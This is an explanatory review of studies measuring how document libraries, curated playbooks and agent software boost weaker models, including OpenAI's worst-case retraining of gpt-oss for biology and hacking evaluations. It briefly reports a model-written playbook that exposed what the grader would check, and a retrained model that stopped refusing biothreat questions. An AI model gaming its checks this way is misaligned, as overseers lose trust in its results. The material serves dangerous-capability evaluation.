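Retrieval can help even when the documents were in the models' training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, text that the models had already seen in training gave 72% to 92% of the gain that unseen text did. A model may not reliably recall text it was trained on, so retrieving that text still helps. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a corpus is harmless just because its contents were probably in the training data.

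### A curated library or the open web

Most of these experiments compare a model's performance with a curated library to its performance with no documents. Real users will usually have web search, so test designers would learn more from measuring how much a curated library adds to web search.

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, isolated this effect better than most by changing only which websites the models could search. They put 130 neurology questions to three search assistants made by Perplexity, first with the whole web available and then with only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The share of correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the cheapest assistant, from 80% to 88% for the middle one and from 81% to 89% for the most advanced.

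With the restriction, the cheapest assistant did nearly as well as the middle one did when the middle one searched the open web. The two ran on the same underlying model, but the middle one could take in more sources. When the cheapest assistant cited at least one news site, blog or similar page, its odds of a better rating halved. Citing such pages had no significant effect on the most advanced assistant's odds, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor sources.

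However, the questions came from the Academy's own guidelines, so the restriction directed each assistant to the source of the answers. Someone assembling a library for an open-ended project would probably gain less, because they don't know which documents will matter.

Lyu and colleagues compared CompactDS with Google. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.3% with neither, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS. This comparison isolates the effect of curation less well because the search methods also differed and many web pages failed to load. The researchers also filtered the web results more strictly, removing any paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. Without this filter, the Google score on one benchmark rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still below the 53.1% with CompactDS. But for the stronger model QwQ 32B, Google and CompactDS gave the same score on difficult science questions.

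In *Search From the Start* (2026), live web search led to more accurate answers than either Wikipedia or a larger fixed collection, although here too the search method changed along with the documents. In *QuCo-RAG* (2025), however, GPT models did worse with a web search tool than with no retrieval at all.

A fixed library also goes out of date. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service whose library of about 670 vetted, expert-written answers dates from 2013. The library often has nothing on events in 2026.

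Expert authorship may matter less than whether the documents fit the question. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on medical exams, it averaged 86.9% with research abstracts, 86.5% with posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers and 83.6% with medical textbooks. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with suitable retrieval could approach larger ones on scholarly tasks, but its system did poorly on biomedical questions because the documents came from the wrong field.

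Shin and Kim tested another kind of curation, improving a collection after building it. They used software to correct the conference transcripts and to filter and rewrite the finished entries. Six human experts and four AI judges all preferred the edited collection. But the models answered no better with it (74.8% accuracy, against 76.7% with the unedited version), and correcting the transcripts without filtering the entries lowered accuracy to 70.6%. An expert's opinion of a collection may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will help a model.

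A larger library can also make a correct passage harder to find. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found that a search ranked a correct passage first for 69% of questions when it had 10 passages to choose from, but for only 27% when it had 2,489. A benchmark that supplies a small, well-chosen library can therefore make retrieval look better than it would be in ordinary use.

### Better searching

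Changing the search method can greatly change a model's score, even with the same document library. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a collection of chemical patents for their open-ended tasks. It scored 29.0 without documents, 31.7 when an embedding model designed for scientific papers searched the patents, and 56.2 with keyword search. A tester who had tried only the embedding model would have concluded that the patents barely helped.

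Differences this large are unusual. When Lyu and colleagues used a stronger embedding model to reorder the passages from an initial search, the average rose from 53.8% to 55.1%. *ReasonIR* (2025) trained a search model for questions that require reasoning and tested it on an existing collection. Small models using it scored 3.9 points higher on a general knowledge benchmark and 7.1 points higher on graduate-level science than they did without documents. These gains were larger than those with the previous best search model of similar size.

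*ReasonIR* also found that results got worse when a small model reworded the science questions before searching. The researchers think the model couldn't write good search queries for such difficult material. A weaker model that does its own searching may therefore have trouble finding the right page as well as understanding it.

Lyu and colleagues estimated how much better the search could get. For each question, they retrieved 100 passages and used the correct answer to pick the three that helped the model most. With these passages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.2% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 63.0% with the best realistic search and 70.1% for Llama 3.3 70B alone. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, and it may favour passages that merely nudge the model towards the right option. But the result suggests that the collection contained much more useful material than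 the model was getting from it.

### When retrieval makes the answers worse

Documents can distract a model from something it knows. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, worked out the overall effect by separating the questions a model could answer alone from those it couldn't:

net change = *u* × *g* − *k* × *l*

Here *u* is the share of questions the model can't answer alone, and *g* is the share of those it gets right with documents. Similarly, *k* is the share it can answer alone, and *l* is the share of those it gets wrong with documents.

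Without retrieval, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. With an ordinary search, it got 51.2% of those wrong and answered only 8.0% of the remaining questions correctly, so its overall accuracy fell by about three points. Pandey then gave it passages that definitely contained the answer. It got 41.6% of the questions it could answer alone wrong and 14.6% of the others right, a net gain of about four points. It still failed on 85% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, most often by writing something unrelated to the passage.

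These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey used a compressed version of the model and accepted only exact answers. Looser marking would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. A passage can also contain the words of an answer without making clear that they answer the question. Other models of about this size gained from documents in the cardiology and general reasoning experiments, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from using them.

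Nourbakhsh and colleagues found similar failures in much larger models. They picked 100 biomedical research questions for which every search method had found enough information to answer. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B from 41% to 58%, but Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama 3.1 70B fell to 26% and the 8B model to 30%, both far below the 41% they scored with no documents.

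Even a small amount of text that seems relevant but isn't can make a model's answers worse. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), one such passage lowered models' scores by 6 to 11 points, although the correct passage was also in the prompt. Retrieval can also make many answers worse while helping on average. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), retrieval helped on average in all three question sets but made more than 30% of the answers worse in one of them.

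Other questions depend on reasoning that no passage can supply. On chemistry calculations, GPT-4o scored 5.0% alone and 8.6% with the collection, while o1 scored 40.8% without it. GPT-4o passed o1's overall average only because of its high scores on the other tasks. On graduate-level physics, CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B from 26.7% to 29.4%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2% alone.

### Whether gains shrink as models improve

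In several studies, stronger models gained less from retrieval. Lyu and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the larger model did worse on graduate-level science with retrieved documents than without them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) found that retrieval raised GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, to about the level of larger ones at classifying signs of risk. The larger models barely changed, and adding the retrieved text occasionally made some of them abandon a correct classification.

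But in chemistry the stronger models gained slightly more. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.3 points, the 70B version 7.4 and o1 8.2. Ning and colleagues found that mid-sized models benefited most from a larger collection. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* offers a partial explanation. Documents raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but more often changed the final choice from wrong to right in larger ones. A small model's probability for the correct answer can rise a lot and still be lower than its probability for a wrong one.

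Models of middling strength seem to have the most to gain from retrieval, probably because very weak models can't make much use of documents and very strong ones already have most of the knowledge that common exams test. Strong models can still benefit when the documents contain information they lack or help with a complicated question. GPT-5, for example, went from 82% to 88% with the radiology reports.

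Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer small models may use documents better, which would increase the gains from retrieval, or may already know more, which would reduce them.

### From ordinary subjects to hazardous ones

A developer can't rule out that a weaker model with a good library will match a stronger model's unaided score. These experiments also give little support to a single safety margin, because a margin that was right for one test would have been badly wrong for another. With the full or best available library, Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points in cardiology, 6.8 on general reasoning and 6.3 in chemistry, but lost 1.9 on the medical exams.

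The figures are much harder to apply to biological weapons or cyberattacks. Almost all the questions here had short, known answers, and the researchers often chose a library that was likely to contain them. A dangerous project has many steps, some of which depend on practical skill, and an early mistake can ruin the later work. A 10-point gain on an exam is weak evidence of how much further someone would get with such a project.

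Retrieval may greatly help a model whose developer filtered hazardous text out of the training data, as it helped Shin and Kim's models, which knew little about the conference sessions and gained more than 50 points from the documents. Results for the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* also suggest this. But filtering might remove so much background knowledge that the model can't tell a useful passage from a distracting one.

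The experiments also tested models without people. None gave a person the same library without a model, so they can't show how much of the gain a person could have got just by reading the documents.

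## How much playbooks and agent software raise weaker models

A good playbook can lift a weaker model above a stronger model that doesn't have one. In the best-known experiment, playbooks raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, more than the difference between Anthropic's smallest and largest models of the same generation. But the stronger model usually improves too when given a playbook, often by more.

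### The SkillsBench experiment

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much playbooks improve a model's performance on practical computer work, such as judging flood risk from river data or analysing an investment fund's filings. The first version, from February 2026, had 84 tasks in 11 fields. Each task ran in an isolated copy of a computer system, and a fixed program judged the result.

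Li and colleagues tested seven pairs of model and agent software with no playbook, with a curated playbook (one that people had selected and checked), and with a playbook the model wrote itself before starting. The task instructions never mentioned the curated playbooks, so the model had to notice and open them. The experiment produced 7,308 valid runs.

| Model | No playbook | Curated playbook | Gain | Own playbook |
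|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | 17.4 points | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 23.3 points | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 14.1 points | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 13.9 points | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | 13.6 points | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 14.5 points | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 16.7 points | 11.0% |
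| Average | 24.3% | 40.6% | 16.2 points | 21.0% |

The 21.0% for self-written playbooks covers only five models, which averaged 22.3% without a playbook. Writing their own therefore cost them about one point.

The gains from curated playbooks varied widely by field. Success rose by 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but by only 6.0 in mathematics and 4.5 in software engineering. In cybersecurity it rose by 23.2 points, from 20.8% to 44.0%. Li and colleagues think playbooks help most in fields whose working methods are rarely covered in training text. If so, the gains in a hazardous field whose methods seldom appear in public might be closer to those in manufacturing than to those in software engineering, but the experiment didn't test this.

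The flood task shows how a playbook can make such a difference. Without one, models improvised, for instance by picking a simple threshold or fitting the wrong statistical distribution. The playbook gave the standard method that US government hydrologists use and explained how to apply it. The models could already program and do statistics, but they usually didn't choose the right method on their own.

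Playbooks made 16 of the 84 tasks worse. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task that involved merging classification trees. Longer playbooks also seemed less useful. The longest lowered success by 2.9 points, while the two best groups, "detailed" and "compact", raised it by 18.8 and 17.1. Tasks with two or three playbooks gained 18.6 points, compared with 5.9 for tasks with four or more. But different tasks came with different playbooks, and nobody tested short and long versions of the same one. The longest playbooks may have belonged to tasks where playbooks help less.

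### Haiku with a playbook and Opus without one

With curated playbooks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the experiment, scored 27.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, the largest model of the same generation, scored 22.0% without them. By the measure used for retrieval, Haiku's gain from playbooks was 152% of the gap between the two models' unaided scores.

If both models have playbooks, however, Opus is further ahead than before. Its lead grows from 11.0 points to 17.6.

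These two comparisons matter for different decisions. If a developer had set a capability threshold at Opus's unaided 22%, Haiku's 11% would look safely below it, but Haiku with playbooks would be above it. Opus's wider lead matters more for marginal risk, because someone who can use Opus with the same playbooks has little reason to choose Haiku. Opus's score is irrelevant, though, for someone who can only run a small model on their own machine.

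Haiku also had more room to improve than Opus. Li and colleagues allow for this with normalised gain, a measure from research on physics teaching. It gives the share of the remaining failures that the playbook removes:

normalised gain = (score with playbook − score without) / (100% − score without)

Haiku's score rose by 16.7 points, which closed 18.8% of the gap between its starting score and 100, or (27.7 − 11.0) / (100 − 11.0). Opus gained more by both measures. Its score rose by 23.3 points, which closed 29.9% of the gap, or (45.3 − 22.0) / (100 − 22.0).

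Normalised gain can make very different changes look alike. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, and so does one that goes from 10% to 55%. Only the second has gone from nearly always failing to succeeding more than half the time. Someone comparing a model with a capability threshold needs the actual scores.

### The revised benchmark

The first version of SkillsBench contained errors. In June 2026, the team announced version 1.1 and said it had worked through every task with several AI laboratories to remove them (reposted by onusoz, 2026). BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* has 87 active tasks and leaves out 14 others. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses the new version. Only 79 of its 87 tasks are also in an earlier 86-task snapshot, and some of those 79 have changed. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable, but the two sets of results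 are still worth considering together.

| | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and agent software | 7 | 18 |
| Average without playbooks | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average with curated playbooks | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Range of gains across pairs | 13.6 to 23.3 points | 4.1 to 25.7 points |
| Gain in cybersecurity | 23.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Gain in software engineering | 4.5 points | 11.6 points |
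| Largest gain in any field | 51.9 points (healthcare) | 28.8 points (natural science) |
| Tasks that got worse | 16 of 84 | 13 of 87 |
| Largest fall on one task | 39.3 points | 7.4 points |

The average gain hardly changed, at 16.6 points, even though Li and colleagues had added newer and stronger models. Most of the extreme results became milder, perhaps partly because the new version has corrected tasks and broader fields, and averages over more models.

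The 18.9-point cybersecurity gain in version 1.1 comes from only seven tasks. Success on one intrusion-detection task rose from zero to 81.5%. If that task is one of the seven, as seems likely, it accounts for about 12 of the 18.9 points, and the other six tasks gained about 8.5 points on average. A developer who used 18.9 points as a safety margin for cyberattacks would be relying heavily on a single defensive task.

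The longest playbooks again helped least, adding 0.7 points compared with 14.5 to 21.5 for the other lengths. Only five tasks had playbooks that long. The test software also dropped the oldest part of the context after about 8,000 tokens, which may have made long playbooks in particular less useful.

Vals AI (2026), a company that tests AI models, has run the benchmark on newer models. Its November 2026 results list gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points from playbooks for ten of them. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, scored 38.1% with playbooks, almost exactly what Grok 4.6 scored without them (its listed score minus its listed gain). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any model with playbooks, 69.8%, at about 9 cents a task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52 a task. Price is therefore a poor guide to which models are weaker once they have playbooks.

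### Whether weaker models catch up

Playbooks widened Opus's lead over Haiku, but they don't widen the gap between every pair of models. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B on the 87 SkillsBench tasks, running each model with three kinds of agent software. Playbooks raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and software, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 gained more than Qwen with every kind of software.

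*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a case where the gap between weaker and stronger models narrowed. It tested six open models on 5,400 questions on subjects such as theorems, logic and medical calculations. The models had to choose a playbook from 50 suggested by a search. Qwen3-4B scored 53.3% this way, the same as Qwen3-235B scored without a playbook, although the larger model has almost 60 times as many weights.

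The table also includes two pairs from SkillsBench 1.1 and one from Tang and colleagues, who gave two models a playbook that the smaller model had developed for questions about documents.

| Study | Weaker model, without and with playbook | Stronger model, without and with playbook | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first version | Haiku 4.5: 11.0%, 27.7% | Opus 4.5: 22.0%, 45.3% | 11.0 | 17.6 |
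| Li and colleagues, version 1.1 | MiniMax M2.7: 18.1%, 34.9% | GLM 5.1: 32.7%, 58.4% | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| Li and colleagues, version 1.1 | MiniMax M3: 29.7%, 53.0% | Opus 4.7: 42.1%, 53.1% | 12.4 | 0.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B: 13.4%, 24.5% | GPT-5.5: 24.1%, 43.7% | 10.7 | 19.2 |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-4B: 38.8%, 53.3% | Qwen3-235B: 53.3%, 62.8% | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B: 29.8%, 37.0% | Llama 3.3 70B: 47.8%, 59.2% | 18.0 | 22.2 |
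| Tang and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-4B: 30.2%, 28.5% | Qwen-3.6-27B: 42.1%, 52.9% | 11.9 | 24.4 |

In five of these seven pairs, the weaker model with a playbook at least matched the stronger model without one. The gap between the two models also widened in five of the seven when both had playbooks. These pairs aren't a random sample, but they show that both effects can occur together.

The type of task may explain some of the difference. With exactly the right playbook, Qwen3-4B went from 22.0% to 73.5% on medical calculations, where the playbook supplies a procedure and often a working program. A small model can do well if it only has to pick out the right numbers and follow a few steps. Most SkillsBench tasks take a specialist one to four hours, which gives a weak model many more chances to go wrong. But the gap between the two Llama models' scores widened on the same questions the Qwen models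 answered, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

As with retrieval, mid-strength models seem to gain the most from playbooks. In version 1.1, Li and colleagues ran 15 models with the same agent software, OpenHands. The five models that gained the most had all scored between 27% and 34% without playbooks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest at 16.0%, gained only 4.1 points.

A playbook can also recommend a method that a model can't carry out. The playbooks for one SkillsBench task, scheduling exams, favour integer programming, an exact mathematical method, although simpler methods are allowed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek succeeded in all three runs without the playbooks and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same software and playbooks, though in one run its exact solver was cut off and it switched to a simpler method.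 On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same playbooks helped some of the nine combinations and harmed others.

### How far to trust the gains

SkillsBench probably overstates what an average playbook does. Li and colleagues looked for tasks that become much easier with a playbook, and rejected those where a playbook made no measurable difference. They also used unusually good playbooks, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public playbooks in general. The 16-point gain is therefore a poor estimate for an arbitrary task and a playbook off the internet. This matters less when testing the most a determined user could achieve, since that user would also look for good playbooks.

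Simply having more text to read could also explain some of the gain from a playbook. Li and colleagues didn't give models an equal amount of irrelevant text or ordinary documentation as a control, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from the procedures themselves. They point out that playbooks the models wrote themselves gave no such gain, but those playbooks could also have failed because their advice was wrong.

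*EconSkills* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that extra text doesn't help by itself. It tested agents that look up economic data on live websites. The agents succeeded on 24.4% of tasks when given five randomly chosen playbooks and 28.1% when given none. However, these tasks were quite different from those in SkillsBench.

Whenever Cheng and colleagues supplied the playbooks, they also told the models to consult them, so the gains include the effect of that instruction.

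All the SkillsBench tasks run in a terminal and have outcomes that a program can check. Li and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to graphical programs, groups of agents or very long projects. The gap on very long projects is serious for dangerous capability evaluations, which are partly about such projects.

### Finding the right playbook

SkillsBench puts suitable playbooks where the model can find them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence on playbooks comes from tests like this, while agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever is installed. Its planned experiments compare no playbook, a chosen playbook and automatic selection from a library, on research tasks in biology and materials science. No results have been published.

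Existing experiments suggest that playbooks lose much of their benefit when they have to be selected from a library. In *EconSkills*, the agent succeeded on 28.3% of tasks when a search picked five playbooks from a library of 50, practically the same as with no playbook. Giving the agent all 50 cut success to 11.4%. The search helped a little on tasks that the library was designed for (48.0% against 44.0%), but slightly reduced success on the others.

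Su and colleagues used a much larger library of 26,262 playbooks, only 636 of which were written for the test questions. Qwen3-4B scored 61.6% when the researchers gave it the right playbook, 53.3% when it chose one from the search results, and 45.5% when they gave it the top search result. Models loaded playbooks about as often when the right one was missing as when it was available, and no more often on questions they couldn't answer without one. Adding plausible but wrong playbooks lowered scores even when the right one was available.

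Sometimes the search doesn't find the right playbook. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (Kolluru and Sportsman, 2026), a search over 690 playbooks returned the correct one among its top five results for 73.5% of requests. Adding a map of how the playbooks relate to each other barely extended the search, because 98.6% of the map's links joined playbooks that the search had already found together.

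A search system that handles one style of request well can also fail almost completely on another. In *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained a system to find software tools for long, detailed requests. When they gave it short requests from another source, using the same tool library, the right tool was among the results only 0.7% of the time.

A person can instead search a public marketplace for playbooks. For 23 tasks that each came with a single playbook, Cheng and colleagues found the five most relevant alternatives among 37,596 public ones.

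| Model | No playbook | SkillsBench playbook | Five public playbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.2% | 49.3% | 37.7% to 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.0% | 44.9% | 36.2% to 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% to 20.3% |

Public playbooks gave DeepSeek roughly half to four-fifths of the full benefit. Qwen got almost nothing from any of them, including the one from SkillsBench. Qwen's scores differ by at most four successes in 69 runs, so their order means little. Choosing playbooks by whether they covered each operation in the task, instead of by general relevance, raised the score with the first-choice playbook by 4.3 to 5.8 points.

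*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 public playbooks on real software projects and found that only a few helped. Those that did usually supplied steps that the agent would have left out, and the best raised scores by 17.7 points. The worst lowered scores by 17.0 points, because agents followed the playbook's template even where it conflicted with the task's instructions.

### Playbooks that models write for themselves

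In version 1.1 of SkillsBench, one session of a model wrote playbooks and a fresh session tried the task with them. Scores were 8.1 points lower than with no playbook for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 lower for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, these falls are weaker evidence about the models' writing than they seem. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by the OpenAI and Google models and found that 10 had never opened the self-written playbooks. In other cases, writing the playbook used up time that the model needed for the task. Some playbooks did contain confidently stated mistakes. One included an instruction to treat measurements in a scanned object as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000 (the checking program has since been changed to accept that reading as well). The clearest success was a playbook that revealed the details the checking program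 would check.

The SkillsBench models also had to write their playbooks before they had practised. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first let models try half of the tasks in a field. A model then reviewed the successful and failed attempts and wrote a playbook, which the researchers tested on the other half. Across 150 combinations of field, model writing the playbook and model using it, the playbook improved performance in 75% and lowered it in the other 25%.

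Most of these gains were much smaller than those from SkillsBench's curated playbooks. The largest was 14.7 points, for GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets. Averaged over all the playbook writers, GPT-5.4 gained 9.7 points on spreadsheets, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 1.5. But on web searches, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 5.3 points and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.0. Being good at a task didn't make a model good at writing playbooks for it. GPT-5.4 had the best unaided spreadsheet score, but the playbooks it wrote were the least helpful, both to other models and to itself.

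*ContinualSkillBench* tested models on 100 linked tasks in each of five fields. On average, models that kept their earlier work and feedback in context improved about as much as those that wrote and maintained playbooks, which raises the question of whether models need to write playbooks at all. Weaker models tended to build up larger collections of narrow playbooks that were hard to reuse. Written playbooks still helped on tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or precise output, and people can pass them to one another.

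### The choice of agent software

Agent software can matter as much as a playbook. Without playbooks, GPT-5.5 scored 24.1% in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with one coding program, OpenCode, and 42.2% with another, Codex. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the gains from playbooks. Qwen3.5-27B scored higher with OpenCode (13.4%) than with Codex (2.3%), so an evaluator who used Codex for both models would make Qwen look almost incapable.

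How much a playbook helps a model can also depend on the agent software. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenHands. Playbooks raised its score from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, but only from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, as the gap between Google's software and OpenHands grew from 2.2 points to 8.0 when playbooks were added. Evaluators who choose their software by comparing scores without playbooks could therefore underestimate how much the choice matters once users add them.

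### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Researchers tried to measure the effect of such additions before packaged playbooks existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by researchers at Epoch and other organisations, expressed the effect as compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to do equally well without the addition.

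Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on some questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on those questions the tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have. Teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing as its original training.

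Most of the techniques in the study had gains above 5 on at least one test, and some had gains above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. But the researchers took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in individual estimates.

METR's 2024 experiment seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score by 26 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own improvements then added only 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

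The two findings are compatible, partly because their baselines differ. The Epoch study counted training models to follow instructions as one of its improvements, and OpenAI had already done that for GPT-4. The 26 points were therefore a large gain of the kind the study describes, and METR was measuring what could still be gained after it. The study also reported results for many techniques on tests that suited them, while METR used a mixture of 12 kinds of task, so a technique that greatly helps with one kind may hardly change the average.

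The units differ too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gains 12 points on a test each time its training compute rises tenfold. Five times as much compute would then add

12 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 8.4 points

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 could therefore be the same improvement as METR's 8 points. It sounds much bigger because large increases in compute often produce fairly small increases in scores.

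METR's result is a poor guide to how much a playbook might help. METR tested only general-purpose improvements, and OpenAI's training had probably already provided some of the same benefits. The models in SkillsBench had also received extensive training of this kind, but curated playbooks still raised their scores by 16 points on average, because the playbooks supplied methods that the models hadn't learned or didn't use on their own.

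## What tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have found

Developers and researchers have tested models in hazardous fields with web browsers, specialist software and extra training, but they have rarely published how much each addition contributed. There is therefore much less evidence on libraries and playbooks in these fields than in ordinary tasks such as medical exams or spreadsheets.

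### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the adversary they had in mind, who knows machine learning well, can collect data from the relevant field, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This adversary could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

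OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help given to novices, who have far fewer resources than this. The researchers point out that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which makes their results roughly an upper bound for novices. Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation relies on the same reasoning. The bound is less reassuring if a skilled person retrains the model and passes it on.

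For biology, the researchers trained the model on public and internal biology data while it used a web browser. Earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests. The resulting model had extra biology knowledge in its weights and could read the open web, but it had no curated retrieval corpus.

They compared it with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with human experts also draws on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

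| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | About the same as all three | Better |
| Tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up on the job | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Better than most individual experts, worse than their consensus |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse than the median expert |
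| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better than all three | Worse than the best fifth of experts |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. In the model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 ranks first on that test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

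The model's clearest weakness was debugging protocols, or written laboratory procedures. The researchers noticed this early and added training data to address it, but the model still fell short of the experts. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that PhD scientists had carried out themselves and that the model can't find online. For ProtocolQA, the researchers blocked websites where the model might have found the answers. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that neither score measures how well the model would debug a procedure if it had a good collection of reference protocols.

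The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing to answer, so the field data had a smaller role, though they don't give a separate figure for it. Having the model answer several times and choosing the most common answer made no difference.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because the researchers didn't retrain those models or give them all the same tools. They acknowledge that this understates the models' worst-case capabilities. It also makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that releasing the model added little risk. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the existing models would be with the same retraining and tools.

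The study also did not test whether a weaker model with added material can match a stronger one without it, because OpenAI gave both gpt-oss and o3 a browser in its biology tests. The retrained gpt-oss mostly fell short of o3.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where finding a hidden piece of text proves that the player has broken in. The model had a web browser and a terminal with security software installed. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles than before the training, though chance could explain the difference. According to OpenAI's model card, it finished three points behind o3 on these puzzles. On five simulated computer networks, where a model must chain several steps together, every model scored zero without help.

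Browser access made little difference. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of runs, and it found something helpful in only 4%. Scaffolding also did little. One scaffold had the model propose several actions at each step and pick the best, but neither this nor the other extra techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

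They also estimated what sheer repetition could achieve. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, so the researchers added an exponent, *α*, to allow for this:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

When *α* is below 1, each further attempt helps less than an independent one would. They estimated from the scores they had that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

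Field material may still help with hacking. The scaffold that chose among proposed actions was general-purpose, and the researchers say that specialist security software and more elaborate scaffolds, among other things, might have raised the scores. In SkillsBench, curated playbooks raised cybersecurity scores by about 19 points, though much of that gain probably came from one defensive task.

The closest thing to a playbook in OpenAI's own tests was a rough plan for attacking each simulated network. The research paper implies that models had some success with these plans, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario with or without them. The documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain part of the discrepancy. In any case, a plan written for one network reveals much more of the answer than a playbook for a whole class of tasks.

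The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, OpenAI judged all the models it had evaluated to be well below the High threshold for cyberattacks, but Astra has since met the higher Critical threshold. A model that loses fewer attempts to general mistakes might gain more from specialist material or might need it less, and the gpt-oss results don't show which.

### METR's review

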